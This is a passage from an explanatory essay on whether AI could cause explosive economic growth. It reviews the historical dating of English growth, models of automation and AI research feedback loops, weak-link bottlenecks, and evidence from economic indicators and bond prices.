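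The early data can't settle this, and Garfinkel came to consider the two accounts at least comparably plausible. That conclusion is fair, and it affects the date of any future acceleration more than its probability. Garfinkel suggests that if growth has jumped twice, a simple estimate could give better than even odds of at least one more jump. But as with Hanson's growth modes, we can infer very little from two jumps about when another would come.

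### When English productivity began to grow

Better records should make the Industrial Revolution easier to date, at least in England, where it began. Population figures there are unusually good from 1541 onwards, because historians worked backwards from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration. England also has wage records going back to the thirteenth century.

The traditional view was that growth began with the Industrial Revolution, around 1800. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during that period. Slower growth in those years means that Britain was already richer when the period began, so some of the growth must have happened earlier. For a given income per person in 1830, growth of 1% a year since 1760 would put the 1760 level at half the 1830 level, while growth of only 0.4% a year would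 put it at about three quarters.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated the starting date from wages and population. When land is fixed and technology doesn't change, more workers mean less land per worker and lower wages. In logarithms, their simplest equation is

w = constant + a − α·l

where w is the real wage, a is productivity, l is the number of workers, and α measures how much wages fall when there are more workers. They estimated α from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population in 1348 for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70.

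With this value, doubling the number of workers cuts wages by 38% if productivity stays the same. If population doubles and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by 62%. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed between those dates. After that, England had more people at any given wage, which means productivity was growing.

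The most likely starting date for growth is 1600, but in the simple version of the model the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%, rising to 73% for a start before 1680. 1600 is also the most likely date in more detailed versions, which add capital and model how population responds to income.

This method can't date the Industrial Revolution, because Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that the second change in growth happened in 1810. It also can't rule out slow growth before 1600, because the best estimate is zero but the 95% range runs from −1% to 2% a decade. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well inside that range. So we can't distinguish stagnation from the slow early growth that hyperbolic growth requires, even with some of the best medieval records.

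The estimates also changed between versions. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces the first abstract. The table compares that abstract with a draft by Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) and the 2024 revision.

| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Later growth per decade | Later rate starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% | 18% | 1810 |
| 2023 | 3% | 6% | 1770 |
| 2024 | 2% | 5% | 1810 |

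The published version by Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) keeps the 1600 start and the 2% rate, but the later acceleration is much smaller than in the first version, mainly because the newer versions treat the falling importance of land separately. Coal and steam engines provided energy that had previously come from forests, fields and animals, so a growing population no longer pushed wages down as much. If the 2024 model ignores this change, it counts the reduced dependence on land as productivity growth, and its estimate for the period after 1810 rises from 5% to 16% a decade.

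The method assumes that employers competed for workers and paid them what an extra worker produced. If medieval employers could hold wages down and gradually lost that power, the resulting rise in wages would look like productivity growth in the model. Bouscasse and colleagues think any such change was slow enough to cause only a small error.

Other methods can give very different results. The economic historian Gregory Clark combined wages, rents and returns on capital into a series in which English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose 96% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the difference to a mistake in an earlier version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550.

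### Why the indicators disagree

English growth has several possible starting dates even if every series is correct, because each series measures something different.

| Indicator | When growth starts or speeds up |
|---|---|
| Output per person | slow growth from 1270 |
| Productivity | about 1600, then faster in the industrial period |
| Famous inventions in steam and cotton spinning | 1712 to the 1770s |
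| Energy use | after 1750 |
| Real wages of building workers | lasting rise after 1800 |

The output series comes from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who find slow but steady growth in output per person from the start of their data. Output per person can rise without better technology, for example when a plague leaves more land for each survivor or when people work more days. By one estimate, working days per person rose far above their medieval level after the early seventeenth century, although historians dispute how much they changed.

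Anyone who relied on wages to detect an acceleration as it happened would have seen a great one in the fourteenth century and missed the real one later. Wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, mostly because so many workers had died. Between 1730 and 1800, they fell slightly while productivity was growing. Friedrich Engels thought factory owners were keeping the gains for themselves, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down slightly faster than productivity pushed them up.

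Inventions take time to affect total output because new industries start small. If a new industry makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 5% a year while everything else grows by 0.5%, it adds less than 0.05 percentage points to total growth. At those rates it takes about 55 years to reach 10% of the economy, and even then total growth is only 0.95%. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but energy use in England and Wales grew by 0.6% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century. The rate rose to 1.6% in the second half, and to 2.6% between 1800 and 1850, almost entirely because of coal.

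The best date for a forecaster to use depends on what they are forecasting. The productivity date comes closest to dating the acceleration in technology, and the wage date comes closest for ordinary living standards. Hanson's dates for when industry came to dominate world output, 1903 or 2020 depending on the model, are later still because most of the world industrialized long after England.

### How long a change takes to show

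Growth varies from year to year, so a few good years don't prove that the trend has changed. Suppose average growth rises from 3% to 4% a year, and yearly growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points (the standard deviation). An economist decides that the trend has changed once average growth since the rise is at least two standard errors above the old rate. If Δ is the rise in growth and σ is the yearly noise, the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. The economist then has an even chance of noticing after

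n = (2σ/Δ)²

years, which is (2 × 2 / 1)², or 16. For a 90% chance, the wait is 43 years. Halving the rise makes the wait four times as long.

| Rise in yearly growth | Even chance of noticing | 90% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 years | 172 years |
| 1 point | 16 years | 43 years |
| 2 points | 4 years | 11 years |
| 27 points (3% to 30%) | first year | first year |

These waits are optimistic because they are calculated as if the economist knew the old rate exactly and knew which year to start counting from, and as if each year's random variation were independent of the last. In practice, economists have to search for the starting year, and if they test many years, some will pass by chance. Requiring three standard errors instead of two makes this less likely, but it raises the 16-year wait to 36 years.

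The exact starting year remains uncertain even with centuries of later data, because only the years close to the change help locate it. For a large sample, the standard 95% range extends about 11 × (σ/Δ)² years on either side of the best estimate. In this example that is 44 years, so a change that happened in 1800 could easily appear to have happened in 1770 or 1830.

The English estimates have the same problem. In the simple version of the model by Bouscasse and colleagues, lasting shocks after 1600 typically moved productivity by about 2% a decade, and temporary shocks or errors moved it by about 4%. With that much noise, growth of 4% a decade starting in 1600 would have an even chance of passing the two-standard-error test after about 35 years. Growth of 2% a decade, the figure in the later versions, would take about 80 years. Nobody in the seventeenth century had such a series, so these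 waits apply only to a historian looking back.

Revising the data can make an apparent acceleration much harder to detect. In the 2021 version, productivity growth per decade rose by 14 percentage points after 1810, which would be detectable within ten years at the same level of noise. In the 2024 version, it rose by only 3 points, which would take almost fifty years to detect, about as long as the remaining data cover. The 2024 version's estimated ranges for growth before and after 1810 also overlap, at 1–4% and 3–8% per decade.

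Explosive growth would be much easier to detect than the start of English growth, but it could still go unnoticed for a while if it began gradually. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and follows the hyperbolic path with a B of 0.55, with yearly noise again at 2 points. An economist comparing average growth with the old 3% would have an even chance of noticing the change after 24 years. By then growth would have reached 5% a year, and it would pass 30% about 31 years after that.

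## Economic models of explosive growth

Economists have built models that explain why growth accelerated in the past, why it later stopped accelerating, and what could make it accelerate again. In most of them, the outcome depends on whether extra output leads to more of every input to production, including the people who work and think of new ideas. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it could lead to more machines that do people's work.

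### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993, Michael Kremer modelled the historical feedback between population and ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea. If one farmer invents a better plough, every other farmer can copy it, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology about twice as fast.

A simplified version of the model has a fixed amount of land and the production function

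Y = A · √P

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. Income per person is A/√P, which falls as the land gets more crowded. In a farming society, population grows until income is back at subsistence, so a 10% improvement in technology ends up supporting 21% more people (1.1²) who are no richer than before. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and so is the growth rate of population itself. A world of 100 million people that grows by 0.05% a year would grow by 0.1% with 200 million people and by 0.4% with 800 million.

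Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Growth in the richest countries then settled at a rate where a growing number of researchers just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This account, called semi-endogenous growth theory, also predicts that growth will slow as population growth falls. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents, TFP growth would eventually drop from 1.25% a year to about 0.3% if research effort grew by 1% a year instead of 4%. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

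In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list three facts that the theory explains. Growth accelerated while technology limited population size, it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed, and its highest long-run rate has been close to that of population, at about 3% a year. They call this moderately strong evidence, but give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of people. Economists already knew these facts when they developed the theory, so explaining them is a weaker test than predicting them would have been.

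The usual forecasts of steady growth are not strong evidence against a change. Davidson looked at models economists use to project output to 2100, and most assume that technology improves at a constant rate. They also take the number of workers from outside projections, so extra output can never produce extra workers.

### When machines can do the work

A common production function for a modern economy is

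Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If A and L stay the same, doubling K raises output by only 32%, because each worker can use only so many machines. Research helps too, but the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 25%.

Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do every job. The economy can then build more labour, just as it builds more machines.

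| What doubles | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Capital | 1.32-fold |
| Capital and research effort | 1.65-fold |
| Capital, research effort and labour | 2.5-fold |

In the middle row, output rises by less than the inputs do. An economy that invests a fixed share of its output therefore takes longer to double its inputs each time, and growth slows unless something else, such as population, keeps growing. In the last row, output rises by more than the inputs, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling of inputs takes 20 years, the next three take 16, 12.8 and 10.3 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 100 years. This is hyperbolic growth again, except that the extra output goes into more machines instead of more children.

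Increasing returns alone would therefore take most of a century to produce extreme growth from today's starting point. It could happen much sooner only if the first doublings were fast too. If the first took 2.6 years, the whole series would take about 13 years.

The feedback loop can still accelerate growth when some inputs are fixed. Suppose a 1% increase in capital, including AI workers, raises output by β percent. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if β plus the return to research, which they put at 0.32, is greater than 1. Land, minerals and other fixed inputs would have to account for more than 32% of production to prevent this. The calculation assumes that extra machines can always make up for a shortage of land or minerals, at least partly.

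### How fast the workforce could grow

Increasing returns are the first of three drivers in Erdil and Besiroglu's review. The second is the speed at which companies could build AI workers, which could make growth explosive even if technology stopped improving. In their model, growth reaches 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) · $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate c by comparing the brain with computer hardware. A dollar of hardware performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, and one estimate of the brain's computation is 3 × 10²² a year. Dividing the second by the first gives $15,000 per AI worker. Growth then reaches 30% if the economy invests about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

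Rearranging the condition gives the growth rate for other costs, with the same 20% investment.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% |

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation and on the assumption that software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computation, growth is 6% instead of 30%. The calculation also assumes that equipment loses much less than 30% of its value each year. If all equipment lost 20% a year, replacing it would use up enough investment to cut growth from 30% to about 10%. But the model also leaves out falling hardware prices and better technology, both of which would speed up growth.

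The third driver is a one-off jump in output from rapid automation. If automation raises output tenfold, the rise must take less than nine years for growth to average 30% a year or more. The same rise over fifty years adds less than 5% a year.

Other models produce similar growth rates through different mechanisms. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one that Hanson published in 2001. In it, machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage and later do most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, close to the rate at which computing capacity improves. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of many models that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

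Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, slow automation, difficulty making AI do what people intend, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to expand quickly, and customers who prefer goods made by people. They take regulation seriously, but think that preventing explosive growth this way would usually require lasting cooperation between countries while the cost of training AI kept falling. They find many of the other objections too vague. For example, physical limits must eventually stop growth, but they count against explosive growth only if the economy would reach them before growth sped up tenfold.

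They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure. Davidson considers many of the same objections, along with the objection that no part of the economy has grown explosively so far, and finds some partly convincing.

### When software improves software

AI research might speed itself up long before robots can run factories. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who can then find more improvements. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty.

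Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. That leads to r more doublings of efficiency, so efficiency doubles faster and faster if r is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work.

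| r | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 25 years |
| 1 | constant | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | 3.3 years |

For the whole American economy, r is about 0.32, so automating research alone would not accelerate growth. Forethought finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1 for AI software. It accepts that two obstacles would slow progress. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and each new generation of AI can take months to train.

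Whether r is slightly above or below the threshold of 1 matters less than it might seem. At r = 0.8, the feedback loop weakens over time, yet software still improves about a thousandfold in 25 years. At r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years, but software would hit some limit before then.

AI could create further feedback loops by designing better chips or helping build more chip factories, since either would allow more AI to run. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. Although it has the highest estimate, the chip production loop may be the slowest to start, because building factories takes longer than changing software.

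*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how such feedback loops combine. Progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the rate of new improvements by 0.6% in the same sector and by 0.5% in the other. If chips stay fixed, software's growth rate falls over time, because 0.6 is less than 1. If both sectors improve by 1%, each produces improvements 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates because 1.1 is greater than 1.

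In the paper's simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The six years start when software research is fully automated, which the simulation assumes and does not predict.

### Tasks that stay slow

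The opposing models start from the fact that most products require many different tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that a few essential tasks can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything else. As automated work gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still slow and expensive, which economists call a Baumol effect. This effect could explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth in rich countries accelerate steadily.

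The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, enough of some tasks can always make up for a shortage of others. Economists who expect bottlenecks assume that σ is below 1.

Suppose that tasks accounting for 90% of spending become free and unlimited, while people still have to do the other 10%. With σ at 0.5, output follows

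1/Y = 0.9/x + 0.1/z

where x is the amount of automated work and z is the amount of human work. Both start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. As x becomes infinite, the first term disappears, and output rises to 10 if z stays the same. If everyone who used to do the automated tasks can switch to the remaining ones, z rises to 10 and output to 100.

| σ | Output if human work stays the same | Output if all workers switch |
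|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A tenfold rise in output would be an enormous change, and it would count as explosive growth by Davidson's definition if it took less than nine years. After that, output would grow only as fast as the remaining human work did. It might also be hard to speed up that work by moving people into it. A translator who loses work to AI can't quickly become a surgeon, and some tasks are slow because they involve waiting, which extra workers wouldn't shorten.

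Most of the gain from automation comes as the last tasks are automated. With σ at 0.5 and human work fixed, making half of all tasks free doubles output, making 90% free raises it tenfold, and making 99% free raises it a hundredfold. If an industry accounts for 2% of spending, as software might, making its products free and unlimited adds only 2% to output. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, or "weak links".

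Weak links also limit research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. In the example above, unlimited AI productivity at 90% of research tasks would raise research effort tenfold. With the λ of 0.75 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, progress would at first be 5.6 times as fast, well short of the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

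In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti applied a weak-links model to major sectors of the American economy and found that better machines were the main source of TFP growth. For individual tasks, the productivity of capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that rate, the productivity of machines relative to people rises about 2.4-fold in thirty years, so the gain from automating a task keeps growing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

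The numbers are preliminary. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract, in which the gap was 5 points on a slightly different comparison. Jones and Tonetti explain in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that the model also assumes newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. If AI automated tasks with lower labour costs first, the gains would be smaller.

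Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with automation spreading through both production and research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, AI brings the pace of improvement in computer chips to the whole economy, and growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Output would then double in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

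Weak links are a good reason to expect software to improve much faster than total output, and growth to be modest while people still do many essential tasks. They are a weaker argument against explosive growth if AI and robots can eventually do everything. In that case no human task holds output back, and the model in which the economy can build more of every kind of labour applies again.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

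Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strongly AI already speeds up its own development. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it in so many ways. Instead they look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress gets faster without more human researchers or computing power. That happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

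- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI
- the gain in capability from better algorithms

The paper estimates the first number at 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. The third number is 6.5 if the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

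Nobody has measured that gain directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required roughly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

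Multiplying the three numbers gives a strength of 0.56, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but different inputs can reverse this result. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the strength of the loop for different combinations of inputs, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

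| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, while research also depends on chips. Both make the true strength lower. But 9% is an average, and AI's help may have increased a lot recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have been worth about 17%, above the threshold. The authors also think the gain per point has been rising.

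In a note on the paper (METR 2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful result may be the list of missing data that AI companies could publish: their spending on human researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how quickly their algorithms improve.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.56, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would if better algorithms did not help research. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. Progress can be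 rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

Even a loop above the threshold could produce only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training an AI model has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them. If each step uses half of the computing power, reducing the improvable step's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

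The supply of chips could also limit the loop. The paper cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers could replace such experiments have been inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs, so if computing power stopped growing, researchers might find many improvements they couldn't use.

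Finally, AI could get much better at "narrow" tasks that computers can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at the "broad" tasks that make up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration more likely in the near term. It would bring great advances in mathematics and software but leave most of the weak links in place.

### From a model to a date

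To predict a date for explosive growth with any of these models, a forecaster has to assume what share of tasks machines can do in each year (the automation path), how much companies invest in the machines, and how quickly other businesses adopt them.

The weak-links formula shows how much the automation path matters. Suppose σ is 0.5 and output would grow by 3% a year without AI. Suppose also that each year machines take over the same number of additional tasks, which then become free and unlimited.

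| Time to automate all tasks | Growth first passes 30% a year | Growth in the last year if automation stops at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | year 46 | 24% |
| 20 years | year 16 | 55% |
| 10 years | year 6 | 106% |

In each row, growth passes 30% about four years before full automation, so the date it does so depends almost entirely on the assumed automation path. If automation stops at 90% on the slowest path, growth never reaches 30%. On all three paths, growth returns to 3% once automation stops.

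The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) has less effect on when growth passes 30%. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 delays that point from year 46 to year 49 on the slowest path. The elasticity matters much more if some tasks are never automated. If automation stops at 90% of tasks, it raises output only 2.2-fold with σ at 0.25, compared with tenfold at 0.5.

The cost of building machines can delay these dates. One AI worker for every person in the American workforce would cost about $2.5 trillion at $15,000 each. At $500 billion a year, buying them would take five years, ignoring wear, or fifty years if each cost $150,000. Higher profits from the first AI workers would probably attract more investment, but local opposition can slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled after such opposition in the first three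 months of 2026.

Adoption can take longer than invention. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If every business adopts each new AI ability ten years after it appears, growth follows the same path ten years later. If some businesses adopt much later than others, growth also rises more gradually and peaks lower.

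Some forecasters calculate the path of automation instead of assuming it. Davidson built a model that links investment and algorithmic progress to the share of tasks AI could do. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the model's median estimate is that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. These estimates cover only cognitive tasks that AI could readily do. Physical work, building machines and adoption by businesses could each add years before output grew explosively.

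## Looking for an acceleration in economic statistics

If machines are taking over from people, ordinary statistics should show it before growth explodes. The owners of machines should receive a growing share of income, businesses should hold more of their wealth in computers and software, and productivity should grow faster. Nordhaus turned these predictions into tests, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021.

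### Nordhaus's six tests

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers and software. The outcome depends on how easily the second can replace the first. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses keep shifting towards the input that is getting cheaper, until it does nearly all of the production. With a constant number of workers, growth follows the rule

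output growth = capital's share × (yearly improvement in capital + growth of the capital stock)

Suppose computers improve by 10% a year and their stock grows by 5%. If capital's share is 40%, output grows by 6%. At a share of 80%, output would grow by 12%, and the higher output would also pay for more capital. Once the stock grew by 15% a year, output would grow by 20%, Nordhaus's threshold. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

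The table compares the model's prediction for each indicator with what Nordhaus found in the 2017 revision, which used American data up to about 2015.

| Indicator | Sign of a coming singularity | Finding | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital | above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 | none |
| Productivity growth | rising | negative | none |
| Capital's share of income | rising towards 100% | positive | about 2100 |
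| Capital per unit of output | rising ever faster | negative, slowly falling | none |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising towards 100% | positive | over a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | rising | negative | none |

Capital per unit of output should rise because better computers count as more capital. The last indicator is a check for progress that official figures miss.

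Nordhaus got his dates by extending the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share was about 40% and had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so at that rate it would reach 80% in 85 years. He gives a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he includes. But he reports that the share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2215. Some of the rise may reflect housing or errors in the data. Information capital was growing mainly through software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

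Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign, while Nordhaus counted three as negative and one as ambiguous. A commenter in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but adds that they use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The tests do show that no broad acceleration had begun by 2015. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because they come from extending a straight line through those years, which can't account for a technology that arrived later.

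### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now grades a revised list of 12 American indicators every month in its Transformation Tracker, originally called the Takeoff Tracker. The list keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes timely, consistent estimates of them. It dropped capital per unit of output because economists disagree about which way it should move. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it would eventually fall, because each machine would produce more once production no longer had to wait for people.

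The additions include output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. This last measure is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, whether at the producer or at any of its suppliers. Suppose a computer maker pays 30 cents of each dollar to its own workers, 30 cents to the owners of its capital and 40 cents for parts. If the parts supplier splits its 40 cents equally between labour and capital, the network-adjusted share is 50%. At 100%, machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without human work.

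The lab grades each indicator in three steps:

1. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how large the fluctuations around the line are and how long they last.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 with similar fluctuations, allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line.
3. It finds the percentile at which the latest one-year average falls among the simulations.

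A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against it, and any other result is neutral.

The simulated paths, however, fluctuate around the line's value in 2010 instead of continuing the old trend. If an indicator has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997, with typical fluctuations of 1 point, and keeps rising at that pace, by 2026 it will be 3.2 points above its 2010 value. That is well past the 95th percentile, so it counts as strong evidence even though the rise hasn't sped up. The lab does this on purpose because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence in itself.

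In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June 2026 copy, seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The update of 1 July moved real interest rates from neutral to mild:

| Grade in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D |
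| Neutral | growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; energy use; two network-adjusted capital shares |

If all 12 indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would probably have received a mild or strong grade by chance. Six did, so something has changed since 2010. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notes describe both strong signals as continuing a historical upward trend, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising in data from the 1990s. According to the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), one of the mild signals, information equipment's share of all equipment, fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now recovered to its level of the early 2000s.

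These grades fit the slow beginning of an explosion and several decades of gradual computerization equally well. The neutral grades seem more informative. If machines were starting to build machines with little human help, the network-adjusted shares should be rising. But the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. The lab concludes that no decisive evidence of transformation exists.

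### What bond prices suggest

Most of these indicators describe what has already happened. Interest rates depend partly on what people expect, so they might give earlier warning. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now. They lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates as well.

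In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θ·g + m

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued in a forum post that, because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

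The theory works best if investors are nearly certain. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for 20 years and then either continues at 2% or grows by 30% a year for another ten. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the 30-year real rate depends on the probability investors give to the boom:

| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

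A 10% chance of explosive growth barely raises interest rates because nearly all of a bond's value comes from futures in which its owner still needs the money. If explosive growth replaces a tenth of those futures, the bond's price falls by about 9%, which adds only 0.3 percentage points of interest a year over 30 years. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they consider it very unlikely.

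#### Does faster growth raise rates in practice?

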